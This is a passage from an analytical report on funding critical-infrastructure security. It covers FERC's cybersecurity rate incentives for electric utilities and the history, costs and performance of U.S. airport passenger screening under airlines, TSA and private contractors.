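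Three days after the attacks of September 11, 2001, FERC assured energy companies that it would let them recover prudent costs of safeguarding the country's energy supplies, and that they could propose a separate surcharge to do so. Companies could therefore act quickly without fearing that FERC would later reject their security spending as unnecessary.

Congress went further in 2005 and made security standards for the grid mandatory. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), an industry body that FERC oversees, writes the standards, and FERC approves them. The same law directed FERC to let utilities recover the prudent cost of complying through the transmission rates their customers pay.

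The standards include rules on staff screening, computer access, physical protection of major substations and recovery after an attack. The strictest requirements apply to large control centers and other facilities whose failure would do the most damage. FERC (2026) estimated that the paperwork takes 1,492 American organizations about 833,000 hours and costs them $64.4 million a year. That averages about $43,000 each, excluding equipment and security work.

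FERC continues to extend the standards, and in March 2026 it approved new requirements for less critical systems, including password protections for remote users and intruder detection, according to T&D World's *FERC Approves Rules to Strengthen Reliability of American Power Grid*. But standards take time to develop, and utilities may need to respond to a new method of attack before a standard is ready. Congress wanted to encourage them to do more than the standards required.

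### The incentive for voluntary spending

In *Cybersecurity Incentives* (2020), FERC proposed a reward for voluntary security spending. The Infrastructure Investment and Jobs Act of 2021 then required FERC to offer incentives for utilities to invest in advanced cybersecurity technology and join programs for sharing threat information. FERC did so in Order No. 893, published as *Incentives for Advanced Cybersecurity Investment* (2023).

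Utilities can apply if they have a cost-based rate on file with FERC, calculated from their expenses and investments as in the formula above. FERC counted about 1,669 eligible utilities. Companies that sell power at market prices can't apply unless they switch entirely to cost-based rates.

The spending must materially improve cybersecurity, and it must be voluntary. FERC will not reward a utility for doing what a security standard, a law or a legal settlement already requires. It also excludes routine costs, such as staff training that changes little from year to year. Most spending must be new, which generally means the utility began it no more than three months before applying.

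FERC keeps a list of pre-qualified spending that it presumes will improve security, although opponents can argue that a particular utility would not benefit. The law firm DWT's *FERC Authorizes Targeted Utility Incentive Rate Options for Advanced Cybersecurity Investments* (2023) reports that the first list contained only the Cybersecurity Risk Information Sharing Program (CRISP), a grid monitoring program, and internal network security monitoring, which looks for intruders already past a utility's outer defenses. For anything else, the utility has to prove the benefit itself. A utility can also apply for help meeting an approved standard before it takes effect.

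The incentive lets a utility treat an expense as a regulatory asset. The utility spreads the expense over up to five years of rates and earns a return on the part it has not yet collected, as it would on equipment. It can do this with expenses from the first five years after FERC's approval. If the spending becomes mandatory during that time, the incentive ends.

### What customers pay

Suppose a utility spends $10 million on network monitoring, and FERC lets it spread the expense evenly over five years and earn an 8 percent return. The figures below are in millions of dollars and leave out income tax on the utility's profit, which customers normally pay too.

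| Year | Not yet collected at start of year | Repayment | Return at 8% | Customers pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0 | 2.0 | 0.80 | 2.80 |
| 2 | 8.0 | 2.0 | 0.64 | 2.64 |
| 3 | 6.0 | 2.0 | 0.48 | 2.48 |
| 4 | 4.0 | 2.0 | 0.32 | 2.32 |
| 5 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0.16 | 2.16 |
| Total | | 10.0 | 2.40 | 12.40 |

Under the incentive, customers pay $12.4 million for $10 million of monitoring. Ohio's consumer advocate opposed it for this reason, arguing that customers would be better off paying the whole expense in one year. FERC replied that customers benefit from paying later because they can use their money in the meantime.

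Which of them is right depends on what customers could do with the money. A household earning 4 percent on its savings would do better to pay at once, because at that rate the five payments are worth about $11.1 million today. A household with credit card debt at 20 percent would prefer to wait, because at that rate the payments are worth only about $7.6 million. The incentive is therefore a loan from the utility to all its customers at 8 percent, whether or not they want to borrow.

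California's utility regulator and the American Public Power Association, which represents publicly owned utilities, wanted FERC to allow this treatment for only half of each expense. That would have cut the extra $2.4 million to $1.2 million. FERC refused because many cybersecurity expenses are small, and half the incentive might not have changed what utilities did.

### The bonus that FERC dropped

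FERC originally proposed a second incentive, which would have added two percentage points to the return that shareholders earn on cybersecurity investments. This was more than FERC usually adds for new transmission lines. FERC reasoned that security investments are smaller, so a bonus of the usual size would not affect a utility's decisions.

Regulators and consumer advocates from several states objected to the cost, as did APPA. Others disputed that the investments were small. The Transmission Access Policy Study Group, an association of utilities that rely on other companies' lines, pointed out that Virginia had approved $910.3 million over ten years for one utility's spending on cybersecurity, physical security and telecommunications. Michigan's regulator argued that the financial risk of a cyberattack already gave utilities a stronger reason to invest than the bonus would.

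The bonus would have been modest in the example above. If shareholders had supplied half of a $10 million investment, two extra percentage points would have brought them $300,000 over five years. Two transmission companies, AEP and ITC, proposed applying a bonus to a utility's whole rate base instead, and AEP suggested that half a percentage point would be enough. On a transmission system worth $4 billion, with half the money from shareholders, that would come to $10 million a year. Managers would certainly notice that amount, but customers would pay the same bonus whether the utility had spent $1 million or $50 million on extra security.

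FERC dropped the bonus from the final rule, which it approved by three votes to one. It argued that much of utilities' cybersecurity spending consists of expenses, so the regulatory asset incentive would be enough encouragement without unduly raising customers' bills.

Commissioner James Danly dissented. He called the rule "a tepid response to a clear Congressional mandate" and made four main objections:

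- FERC had excluded more than 2,500 sellers that charge market prices, although the act covered public utilities in general.
- Congress had asked for technology that enhances security, and FERC had raised the bar by demanding a "material" improvement.
- Dropping the bonus left too little reason to invest. FERC's own chairman had earlier written that anything less than the original proposal would probably fail to change utilities' behavior.
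- The act called for incentives that included performance-based rates, which reward results instead of spending, and FERC had only considered them.

Danly suggested that FERC could tie a utility's rates to the number and severity of its cybersecurity incidents. That would be risky, because a utility that looked harder for intruders might find more of them and earn less. FERC considered performance-based rates premature, since it is hard to tell whether a security investment has worked.

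FERC also declined to check whether each investment had the promised effect on security, because nobody can know which attacks a defense has deterred. Utilities must report every year what they spent and how the spending relates to the approved project. A regulator can therefore catch a utility that charges for monitoring it never bought, but will have trouble telling whether the monitoring was worth the money.

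### No applications in the first 15 months

FERC expected about 50 applications a year for its cybersecurity incentives. By September 27, 2024, almost 15 months after the rule took effect, no utility had applied, according to Morgan Lewis' *Why Haven’t FERC Cybersecurity Incentives Incentivized Cybersecurity Investments by Electric Utilities?* (2024). Nobody seems to have published a later count.

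Morgan Lewis, a law firm, offered four explanations for the lack of applications. The incentive was worth too little, because most of the eligible projects probably cost only a few million dollars. The pre-qualified list was too short. An application could lead to an expensive legal dispute. And FERC had discouraged companies that sell at market prices from applying. The last explanation may account for why those companies stayed away, but it doesn't explain why none of the 1,669 eligible utilities applied.

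The small reward and the legal costs together are the best explanation. Suppose a utility defers $2 million of expenses on the same terms as in the table. Customers would pay it a return of $480,000 over five years, but most of that would go to the lenders and shareholders who supplied the $2 million. If those investors would have accepted a 7 percent return and FERC allowed 8 percent, the net gain would be about $60,000.

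FERC estimated that an application would cost $7,280 and each annual report $3,640, or about $25,000 over five years. That would leave the utility with about $35,000, which one contested hearing could easily use up. The gain shrinks further if the monitoring also protects power plants and local lines, because FERC's incentive covers only the share of the cost that belongs in the rates it regulates. If that share were a quarter, the gain before paperwork would be $15,000, less than the paperwork would cost.

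A utility can also recover the same prudent expense through its ordinary rates, which is simpler than applying for the incentive and returns its money sooner. Utilities that ignored the incentive may therefore have bought the same security anyway. The lack of applications is strong evidence that the reward was unattractive, as Danly had predicted, but little evidence of how well utilities protect themselves. It also does not prove that the dropped bonus would have worked, since that bonus would have added only $60,000 on a $2 million investment.

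The list of eligible spending may also get shorter in practice. In *Critical Infrastructure Protection Reliability Standard CIP-015-1* (2024), FERC proposed making internal network monitoring mandatory for some grid systems. By February 2026, FERC listed the standard as mandatory, with an estimated 400 organizations affected. Once the requirement takes effect for a utility's systems, the incentive for that monitoring ends, which would leave CRISP as the only one of the original two items still eligible.

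This sequence makes sense if an incentive is meant to pay early adopters until everyone has to follow. But utilities have less reason to apply when the reward may end before its five years are up.

### The shared monitoring program

The Department of Energy and participating utilities share the cost of monitoring under CRISP, and the utilities can seek to recover their share from customers. The utilities place sensors at the edge of their networks, and the sensors send traffic data to analysts at a department laboratory. The analysts compare the data with government intelligence and look for patterns across utilities. An information-sharing center run by NERC then distributes warnings.

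CRISP resembles CISA's CyberSentry, except that CyberSentry's partners pay nothing. Taxpayers help pay for the intelligence and analysis that a utility could not buy elsewhere, and customers help pay for monitoring the network that serves them. This follows the British principle of sharing the cost, except that the company can pass its share on to customers.

Utilities still face obstacles to joining such a program. FERC named sensor costs, membership fees, the work of sharing information and worries about confidentiality. Legal protection also matters to utilities, which in November 2026 joined other industries in urging Congress to renew the 2015 information-sharing law (Geller, 2026, *Electric utilities join industries urging renewal of cybersecurity information-sharing law*).

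FERC made the incentive more generous for information sharing than for other spending. A utility can apply even if it joined the program years ago, and it can keep deferring new costs for as long as it takes part voluntarily. FERC justified this partly by the spillover benefits to other participants and their customers.

The Transmission Access Policy Study Group objected that this created a perpetual incentive. If a utility spent $1 million a year on the program, recovered each year's cost over five years, and earned 8 percent on the unrecovered balance, it would eventually have $3 million left to recover at the start of every year. Customers would then pay $240,000 a year on top of the $1 million. Some of that would reward utilities for staying in a program they had already chosen to join. The payment may still be worthwhile if it keeps members from leaving, but FERC offered no evidence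 that members would leave without it.

### Customers who cannot leave

Charging customers for security requires a monopoly. A power plant in a competitive market receives the market price whatever it spends on security. If it spends $10 million more than its rivals and tries to charge more, buyers will choose another plant. The Electric Power Supply Association, which represents such sellers, asked FERC for a separate charge to cover their security costs. California's regulator warned that this would interfere with competition by giving some sellers extra income that did not depend on their prices.

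Without a regulator, a utility that owns the only power line into a town could raise prices as far as customers could bear and attribute the increase to security. The regulator makes the arrangement fair by limiting the charge to prudent costs and an approved return. In exchange, the utility can be reasonably sure of recovering what it spends.

Customers must also be unable to avoid the charge. Suppose a utility collects $10 from each of a million customers. If a tenth of them leave, the rest must pay $11.11 each to raise the same amount, which gives more of them a reason to leave. Utilities already have a mild form of this problem when factories generate their own electricity, but it would be severe for a frontier AI developer, whose customers can switch to a rival's model. A uniform charge across all competitors can avoid the problem without a monopoly, as the security fee on air tickets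 does.

Because customers cannot leave, they are a reliable source of money, but the charge also resembles a tax. A poor household may pay as much as a rich one that uses the same amount of electricity, whereas the rich household would pay more under an income tax. Customers may also pay for benefits that go to others. The 2021 act allowed extra incentives for protecting electric facilities critical to national defense. Danly complained that FERC had left these incentives out of its rule. If FERC had included them, a utility's customers would have paid more for security that the whole country needed.

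## The case for a federal takeover, as with airport screening

Before September 2001, American airlines paid for the screeners who searched their passengers for weapons. At large airports, several companies ran checkpoints for different airlines, and anyone who got past one checkpoint could walk freely around the secure area. Poor screening at one checkpoint could therefore endanger other airlines' passengers. An airline that hired better screeners had to cover the expense through its fares or profits, while its competitors shared the benefit. Unlike an electric utility, it risked losing customers if it raised prices.

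The argument for a federal takeover is that if competing companies underspend on a task whose failure would be a national disaster, the state should do the task itself. A federal agency doesn't have to match a rival's ticket prices, so it can pay screeners enough to keep them. On this view, keeping hijackers off airliners is closer to guarding a border than to providing an airline service, and the public should pay for it even though airlines own the planes. The alternative was to demand more from the airlines, which the government had already been trying to do for almost 30 years.

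### Screening by the lowest bidder

In 1973, after a series of hijackings, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) ordered airlines to screen every passenger. The FAA wrote the rules and tested the checkpoints, and most airlines hired security companies to staff them. Airlines typically gave the contract to the lowest bidder, according to Kenneth Mead, then the Transportation Department's inspector general, whose office had audited airport security for years (Mead, 2003, *Statement Before the National Commission on Terrorist Attacks Upon the United States*).

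Low bids kept screeners' wages low. According to GAO's *Aviation Security* (2000), companies at many of the largest airports started screeners at $6 an hour or less, and some paid the legal minimum of $5.15. At one airport, screeners started at $6.25 while a fast-food restaurant in the same building offered $7.

Few screeners stayed long. Turnover at 19 large airports averaged 126 percent in the year to April 1999, ranging from 37 percent in Honolulu to 416 percent in St. Louis. It was 207 percent at Boston's Logan airport, where two of the planes hijacked on September 11 took off (Los Angeles Times, 2001). An earlier study found that about 90 percent of the screeners at any checkpoint had less than six months' experience.

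FAA agents posing as passengers tested screeners by carrying guns and other standard test objects. Screeners missed 13 percent of the objects in 1978, which both the FAA and the airlines considered alarming, and 20 percent in 1987. Detection rates kept falling in the 1990s, according to GAO's *Aviation Security* (2001), and were even lower when testers behaved more like real terrorists. The FAA stopped releasing the rates in 1997.

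The FAA could fine an airline up to $11,000 when a screener missed a standard object, but it was slow to set higher standards. Congress told the agency in 1996 to start certifying screening companies, and the agency planned to issue the final rule in the week of September 10, 2001.

Airlines also underused their screening equipment. The FAA had supplied explosives-detection machines that cost about $1 million each and could check 125 suitcases an hour, yet Mead's auditors routinely found most of them checking 250 to 750 bags a day, or two to six hours' work. Airlines worried that checking more bags would delay flights. For years they had also resisted matching every bag on a domestic flight to a passenger on board, saying it would bring air travel to a standstill. They adopted the practice after the attacks, and flights continued.

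However, bad screening may not have caused the attacks. The regulators who wrote the screening rules did not anticipate hijackers who carried box cutters and were willing to die, so even a skilled and well-paid screener who followed the rules might have let them through.

Critics of the American system could also point to foreign practice. Of 102 other countries with international airports, only Canada and Bermuda made airlines responsible for screening. GAO visited five countries and found screener turnover of about 50 percent or less in each. In joint tests with the FAA, one country's screeners found more than twice as many test objects as American screeners did. But many of these countries hired private companies to staff the checkpoints, so their experience supports taking screening away from airlines but is weak evidence on whether screeners should be government employees.

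### One year to hire a federal workforce

President Bush signed the Aviation and Transportation Security Act on November 19, 2001, ten weeks after the September 11 attacks. The act created the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) and gave it one year to put federal screeners at passenger checkpoints, except at five airports that kept private staff under federal supervision. TSA also had to start screening all checked bags for explosives by the end of 2002. It kept the existing security companies working until its own staff arrived.

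The new agency initially had 12 employees. By December 31, 2002, it had hired 56,267 screeners for about 433 airports, nearly three times as many as the airlines' contractors had employed. The hiring went far over budget.

TSA hired NCS Pearson to find and test applicants. The original contract allowed $104 million to recruit 30,000 screeners through Pearson's existing offices, or about $3,500 per screener. The final bill was $741 million, or about $13,000 for each screener hired.

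The DHS Office of Inspector General's *Review of the Transportation Security Administration's Management Controls Over the Screener Recruitment* (2005) traces much of the increase to decisions TSA made in a hurry. The agency signed the contract before it knew how many screeners it needed. Within a month it decided that applicants should not have to travel more than two hours and told Pearson to open about 150 temporary testing centers, apparently without working out the cost. More applicants failed than Pearson had expected, so it tested over nine times as many people as planned, in less than half the time.

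One of the centers, a resort hotel in Telluride, Colorado, cost $1.7 million, or almost $40,000 for each person hired there, according to Government Executive's *Management flaws cited for cost hikes on screener hiring contract* (2006). Federal auditors questioned $298 million of Pearson's expenses because they were poorly documented. TSA settled for $144 million less than Pearson had billed, and Pearson later repaid $5.6 million over allegations that it had charged the wrong rates for subcontractors' labor, according to Washington Technology's *NCS Pearson to refund government for TSA overcharges* (2008).

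TSA had similar trouble with the companies that ran the checkpoints in the meantime. The Transportation Department's Office of Inspector General found that TSA had weak controls over its contracts with them. In July 2002, the office recommended an audit because TSA had still not negotiated the actual rates it would pay.

By early 2003 the agency was $3 billion short. Pearson's president, Mac Curtis, defended the company in Washington Technology's *TSA faces $3 billion funding shortfall* (2003), saying, "We had immovable deadlines." The inspector general's account largely supports his claim, though it does not cover whether Pearson's own costs were reasonable. The larger workforce would have raised the bill under any plan. But a government with time to count the jobs first could have negotiated a fixed price, so the overrun is a stronger argument against rushing a takeover than against the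 takeover itself.

### Passengers, airlines and taxpayers

Screening was cheap before the federal takeover. GAO estimated that airlines spent about $448 million on it in 2000, or roughly 84 cents for each of the 530 million passengers screened. TSA's screening budget for fiscal year 2004 was more than $3.1 billion, about seven times as much, although it paid for much more baggage screening.

Congress divided the cost of aviation security among passengers, airlines and taxpayers. Passengers paid $2.50 each time they boarded a plane, up to $5 for a one-way trip. If the fees fell short, TSA could also charge the airlines, up to the total they had spent on screening in 2000. Taxpayers covered the rest. GAO's *Aviation Fees* (2005) reports the result for fiscal year 2004, when the whole aviation security budget was about $3.7 billion.

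| Who paid in fiscal year 2004 | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Passengers, through the ticket fee | $1.8 billion | 48% |
| Airlines | $319 million | 9% |
| Taxpayers | $1.6 billion | 43% |

The Homeland Security inspector general later reported that receipts for that year were lower, at $1.6 billion from passengers and $283 million from airlines. By those figures, taxpayers paid nearly half.

### How much the airlines had spent in 2000

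The government limited the airline fee to what airlines had previously spent on screening. This seemed reasonable because airlines no longer had to screen anyone, so paying that amount would leave them no worse off. But the government did not know how much they had spent and had to ask them for the figures.

In August 2001 the airlines' trade association, the Air Transport Association, told GAO that federal security requirements cost the industry nearly $1 billion a year. The head of Delta Air Lines repeated the figure to Congress eight days after the September 11 attacks. After allowing for spending on other kinds of security, TSA estimated that screening alone had cost $750 million.

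TSA then sent each airline a form asking for its screening costs for 2000. Each airline would pay one-twelfth of that amount every month. The costs the airlines reported totaled $319 million.

The association now described the earlier numbers as "best guesses" that covered all kinds of security. It said they came from a less-than-rigorous survey of a few airlines. GAO found no documented basis for them.

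Congress ordered GAO to make its own estimate. GAO used billing records from nine screening companies to calculate a rate of about $17,000 a year per screener, then applied that rate to the rest of the industry. It also gathered data from 59 airports and interviewed 12 airlines. It concluded that screening had cost between $425 million and $471 million.

| Screening cost in 2000 | Airlines' reports | GAO's middle estimate |
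|---|---|---|
| Screening companies | $293 million | $334 million |
| Airport charges for police and checkpoint space | $5 million | $80 million |
| Airlines' own costs | $21 million | $34 million |
| Total | $319 million | $448 million |

More than half of the gap came from airport charges, especially for police. The airlines reported $1.5 million for police at checkpoints, while GAO estimated $66 million. Airlines said they had no ready record of this cost and were still paying it. Both statements could be true because airports charged for police differently, with Dallas Fort Worth billing airlines for the full cost and Los Angeles billing them for none of it.

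The gap does not prove that the airlines were dishonest. Their accounts did not track screening separately, and GAO also had to rely on assumptions because the largest screening company's records were incomplete. But the airlines gave a higher figure when describing their burdens to Congress than when the figure would determine their bill. According to the DHS Office of Inspector General's *Review of the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) Collection of Aviation Security Service* (2006), TSA required each airline to have its form independently audited, and the auditors generally could not confirm the figures.

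GAO's estimate eventually led TSA to collect more from the airlines. A later update to GAO's *Aviation Fees* (2005) says that TSA raised the fees of 34 airlines by a total of $8.3 million a month, which closed about three-quarters of the gap, and collected back payments in 2007. By then the airlines had been paying the lower amount for five years. GAO valued the extra receipts at $629 million.

A fee based on a company's own report of its past spending has two faults. First, it rewards underreporting. An airline that left out $10 million would have paid $10 million less in each year that the fee lasted. Second, even with honest reports, it charges the most to the companies that had taken security most seriously. An airline that had spent twice as much per passenger as its rival would have owed twice as much per passenger, while airlines that had not flown in 2000 were exempt until 2005. A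 fee on AI developers based on their earlier security budgets would have the same faults.

The passenger fee was easier to check because it depended on tickets sold. The inspector general still found that airlines had misapplied the rules for complicated itineraries, which may have cost TSA $7 million a year, or less than half a percent of what passengers paid. By comparison, the airlines' reports of their screening costs were 29 percent below GAO's estimate.

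### The refund of 2003 and the end of the airline fee

Airlines had operating losses of $20.7 billion between 2001 and the third quarter of 2003 and blamed part of them on security charges. In May 2003, on orders from Congress, TSA paid $2.3 billion to 66 airlines, according to GAO's *Summary Analysis of Federal Commercial Aviation Taxes and Fees* (2004). Each airline's share depended on the airline fees it had paid and the passenger fees it had collected. Congress also suspended both fees from June through September.

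Passengers might have expected the refund, since the fee appeared on their tickets, but the airlines replied that they lacked the power to raise prices and so the fee came out of their own revenue. Fares that summer give this claim some support. When the fees stopped, airlines generally raised their fares, and passengers paid about the same total as before or more. If a $200 ticket includes a $5 fee and still costs $200 without it, the airline had been giving up the $5. GAO warned that other factors could have affected fares over the same months, and the increases were smaller on routes with a low-cost competitor.

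In July 2014, Congress replaced the passenger fee for each boarding with a flat $5.60 for each one-way trip. This more than doubled the fee for a nonstop flight but added only 60 cents for a trip with a connection. Congress ended the separate fee on airlines that October. Under Title 49 of the U.S. Code, passengers still pay $5.60 each way, up to $11.20 for a round trip.

Much of the increase went to reducing the federal deficit rather than to security, because the same law sent a fixed amount of fee money to the Treasury's general fund each year. The U.S. Travel Association's *TSA Airline Passenger Security Fees Intended for Security Not Deficit Reduction* shows receipts rising from $1.88 billion in fiscal year 2013 to $3.51 billion in 2015. The Treasury took $1.19 billion of that extra $1.63 billion. The remaining $440 million or so was about what TSA had lost when the airline fee ended,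 so passengers were in effect paying the airlines' share as well as helping to reduce the deficit.

The Treasury's share of the fee money was $1.64 billion in fiscal year 2026 and is $1.68 billion in 2027. The amounts set by law since 2014 total $18.3 billion. From October 2027, all of the fee money is supposed to go toward aviation security, but Congress has already extended the diversion twice.

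Congress can replace the diverted money from general taxes, in which case checkpoints lose nothing, so the travel industry overstates the harm when it objects that passengers are paying for a service they don't receive. But passengers can no longer tell from the fee what screening costs, and raising it does not guarantee better screening. TSA also still depends on the yearly budget, because the law generally lets it collect the fee only if Congress has approved the spending in advance. Britain's nuclear police, by contrast, can bill their customers without waiting for an annual vote.

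### Whether federal screeners did better

Mead told the 9/11 Commission in May 2003 that aviation security was "noticeably and demonstrably much tighter" than before the attacks. He pointed to a larger workforce, more armed marshals on flights, stronger cockpit doors and explosives-detection machines that no longer sat idle. These are measures of effort and don't show how many weapons still got through.

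Six months later, GAO's *Aviation Security* (2003) reported that TSA had collected little information on that question. TSA's internal affairs office had run 733 covert tests at 92 airports, covering about 1 percent of screeners. The agency called the results a "snapshot" and did not treat them as a measure of performance. Software that tests screeners by projecting images of weapons onto their X-ray screens had been off since the attacks, and TSA was only beginning to restore it. Meanwhile, a college student had left box cutters, bleach and clay resembling plastic explosive on airliners.

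Even a full set of results would be hard to compare with the older ones, because the failure rate depends heavily on what the testers carry. The official rate was 20 percent in 1987. A former member of the FAA's own covert team told Salon (2004) that the team got suspicious objects past checkpoints nine times out of ten in the 1990s. This is one man's recollection, but both figures could be right if his team hid things better.

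An agency can also raise its score by changing the mix of tests. In 1999, GAO found that the FAA had reported progress after using more of the easy objects in its tests. Suppose screeners find 80 percent of ordinary test guns and 40 percent of realistic bombs. If the tests are split evenly between the two, the score is 60 percent. If guns make up four-fifths of the tests, the score rises to 72 percent even though the screeners have not improved.

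Even if federal screeners did find more weapons, the reason might be either their employer or the far larger budget and almost threefold increase in the number of screeners. A private company with the same advantages might have improved as much. The attacks also made everyone more alert for a while, and Mead warned that this would fade.

### One agency as operator and regulator

The 2001 act made TSA responsible both for screening passengers and for setting the standards screeners must meet. Critics consider this the central flaw of the takeover. Reporting failures at its own checkpoints embarrasses the agency's managers, and TSA can't fine itself as the FAA could fine an airline. Before the attacks, GAO had presented airlines and airports with four alternatives, including a federal agency and a government corporation. The FAA would have remained a separate regulator under all four.

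TSA's early record gives the critics some support. Its first performance reports measured whether it had met Congress's deadlines but did not cover whether screeners could find weapons. By contrast, an outside regulator grades the exercises of Britain's nuclear police every year.

Defenders of the takeover answer that the old system had a separate regulator, and it failed. The FAA had a duty to promote air travel as well as keep it safe, and the airlines could lobby against rules that cost them money. The Nation's *Boodle & Airline Security* says the airlines gave more than $65 million to federal candidates and parties after 1990 and spent about the same amount on lobbying between 1997 and 2000. The industry opposed checking all airport workers for criminal records because of the expense. The Nation is a magazine of opinion, but the five-year delay of the certification rule fits its account.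 TSA has no profits to protect, and outsiders such as GAO and the inspector general still audit it and publish their findings.

The reply shows that a separate regulator is not enough when the companies it oversees can wear it down, but not that TSA should regulate itself. Once the airlines no longer ran the checkpoints, they had less reason to fight strict standards for screeners, so an independent regulator would have had an easier job after 2001 than the FAA had before. Auditors are only a partial substitute for a regulator, because GAO can recommend changes but not order them.

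Federal employment did not remove the airlines' influence either. In Mother Jones' *Flight Risk* (2004), a lead TSA screener in Orlando said that airline officials came to checkpoints to demand more open lanes, and that managers agreed even when they didn't have enough staff to run them. The airlines still wanted short lines, and they no longer paid the full cost of the extra screeners.

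## The case for private staff under federal control, as at some airports

A private company screens passengers at San Francisco International Airport, as was the case before September 2001, but since 2002 it has answered to TSA instead of the airlines. TSA pays the company, writes its procedures and supervises its staff. Supporters argue that the state can pay for security and set its standard without employing the people who provide it. In their view, the old system failed because airlines hired the lowest bidder and the FAA was slow to demand better, and a government can correct both faults by paying well and enforcing a high standard.

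Hiring a contractor also partly answers the complaint that TSA both runs checkpoints and evaluates them. An agency has less reason to hide a contractor's failures than its own, and it can replace the contractor. Private screening is common abroad, and more than 80 percent of Europe's commercial airports use it, according to PBS's *What to know about TSA Gold+* (2026). Opponents reply that searching passengers is the government's job, and that a contractor adds a layer of managers and a profit that the public must pay for.

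### How an airport gets private screeners

The 2001 act exempted five airports from the federal takeover. In November 2002, TSA began a two-year pilot there, with one airport from each of its five categories of size and risk. San Francisco and Kansas City were among them. TSA opened the arrangement to all commercial airports in November 2004 as the Screening Partnership Program (SPP), which works as follows:

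1. The airport's operator applies to TSA.
2. TSA decides whether the application meets a test set by Congress.
3. TSA chooses a contractor and signs the contract. The airport does not choose the company.
4. The contractor hires screeners under the same hiring and training standards that apply to federal ones, and must give them at least the same pay and benefits. They follow the same procedures.
5. A federal security director, TSA's senior official for the airport, oversees the work, and the federal government pays for it. TSA also owns the screening equipment, according to Bachelor (2026), in *Three Airports Join TSA's Privatized Gold+ Security Screening Program*.

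Since TSA pays for screening either way, an airport saves nothing by switching to private screeners. Aviation associations told GAO that airports would be more interested if they could pick the contractor and keep part of any savings. In a 2007 survey by an airport trade association, 22 of 31 respondents had no interest in joining the private screening program. Many were satisfied with TSA, thought screening was a federal responsibility, or disliked that they would have no managerial control. Some airports also feared lawsuits after an attack, although federal law protects an airport from claims over its choice to use private screeners and over the screeners' negligence.

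Private screeners work at only 20 airports today, while federal officers work at about 400. San Francisco accounts for much of the private program's share of passengers. The contractor there employs 1,279 people, compared with 47,000 federal officers.

### How Congress reversed the test for approval

The 2001 act allowed private screening if its quality would match or exceed that of federal screening. In January 2011, TSA's administrator set a stricter standard, saying he would not expand the program beyond its 16 airports without "a clear and substantial advantage". GAO's *Screening Partnership Program* (2012) reports that TSA turned down six airports in 2011 because they had not demonstrated such an advantage.

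Congress changed the test in February 2012, requiring TSA to approve an application if it found that private screening would not compromise security, make screening less effective or make it less cost-efficient. An airport where private and federal screeners would do equally well at the same cost could therefore expect approval, where it could have expected a refusal under the old test. Four of the six rejected airports reapplied, and TSA approved all four. A 2018 act uses the same three conditions, according to TSA's *Screening Partnership Program*.

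The new test made the cost comparison more important, because TSA can refuse an airport if private screening would be less cost-efficient. For fiscal year 2013, a House committee recommended about $160 million for private screening, partly to encourage TSA to use it more. The corresponding Senate committee recommended about $143 million and expected TSA to reject any new contract that cost more than federal screening.

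### What the cost studies found

TSA paid Catapult Consultants $442,521 to compare private and federal screening. In its 2007 study, Catapult first matched six airports that used private screeners with six similar airports that used federal ones, such as San Francisco with Boston's Logan and Kansas City with Salt Lake City. It then used data from about 450 airports to build a statistical model of what federal screening would have cost at the six privately screened airports.

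In February 2008, TSA published its own study of those six airports, which it treats as the official study. TSA used the contractors' invoices for fiscal year 2007 and estimated what it would have spent running the checkpoints itself. GAO reviewed the study the next year and found ten limitations, seven concerning cost and three concerning performance. TSA revised its cost estimate in January 2011.

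Five months later, the House transportation committee published *TSA Ignores More Cost-Effective Screening Model*. According to HSToday's *House Committee Report Disputes TSA Findings On Private Airport Screening* (2011), the report compared San Francisco's private screeners with the federal screeners at Los Angeles and reached the opposite conclusion from TSA.

| Study | Method | Result for private screening |
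|---|---|---|
| Catapult, 2007 | Six private airports matched with six federal ones | 17% more expensive |
| Catapult, 2007 | Statistical model based on about 450 airports | 9% more expensive |
| TSA, 2008 | Contractors' invoices against an estimate of TSA's own costs | 17.4% more expensive |
| TSA, revised 2011 | The 2008 comparison with more federal costs and several years of data | 3% more expensive |
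| House committee, 2011 | San Francisco against Los Angeles | More efficient and cost-effective |

### Why the cost estimates disagree

Much of the drop from 17 percent to 3 percent came from counting costs that TSA had left out. The agency was measuring the effect on its own budget, so it ignored some costs of federal screeners that other parts of the government would pay, including part of their pensions. It also omitted workers' compensation and liability insurance, and it did not subtract the corporate taxes that contractors paid from the cost of using them.

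At GAO's request, TSA added some of these items, and the gap fell from 17.4 to 14.5 percent. Fairly small omissions can make that much difference. If federal screening at an airport appears to cost $100 million and private screening costs $117.4 million, adding $2.5 million to the federal figure reduces the gap to 14.5 percent. The 2011 revision also included certain retirement costs and accounted better for managers whose jobs overlapped.

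GAO called the revised figure a more reasonable basis for comparison but did not verify it independently. TSA had not yet given a margin of error for the estimate or fully justified the assumptions behind it. Because the gap was only 3 percent, an error of a few points could mean private screening was cheaper. In a November 2015 report on the program, GAO was still recommending better cost estimates.

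The evidence on overlapping management is mixed. At one private airport, overheads accounted for half of an estimated $14 million difference in cost. Contractors at four of the six private airports GAO visited said TSA's managers duplicated the work of their own supervisors, but TSA officials at three of the airports denied this. GAO reviewed the organization charts and found no obvious duplication.

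One TSA official said the program could waste money by duplicating training staff. If a large airport had private screeners while the smaller airports managed from it kept federal ones, TSA and the contractor would each need people to train their own staff. The official suggested contracting out whole regions instead. If he was right, part of the extra cost came from running two systems side by side, and that part would shrink if either one took over the region.

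The comparison depends as much on which airports are chosen as on which costs are counted. Catapult's two methods gave results eight percentage points apart for the same six airports. The House committee compared only one pair of airports, so any difference between them could have affected its result. Suppose two airports each handle 40,000 passengers a day. One has four separate checkpoints and needs 400 screeners, while the other has a single hall where staff can move to the busiest lane, so it needs only 250. The second would handle 160 passengers per screener and the first only 100, even if the screeners were equally good.

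Some airports also joined the program because they needed screeners. Two airport managers told GAO that TSA had strongly suggested they apply because the agency was short of federal screeners. A third joined to get screeners for another airport he managed. If airports where hiring is difficult are more likely to have private screeners, private screening will look expensive for reasons unrelated to who employs the screeners.

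### Whether private screeners find more weapons

TSA's 2008 study found that airports with private screeners performed at an average level. Only two of its five measures tested screeners' skill: how often they spotted false weapons on their X-ray screens and how they did on their annual recertification test. The other three covered waiting times and how fully the airport used its checkpoints.

TSA called an airport average if it fell within one standard deviation of the mean for its category, a range that includes about 68 percent of airports. If screeners in a category spotted 80 percent of the false weapons on average, with a standard deviation of 8 points, an airport that spotted 72 percent and one that spotted 88 percent would both be called average, even though the first missed weapons more than twice as often.

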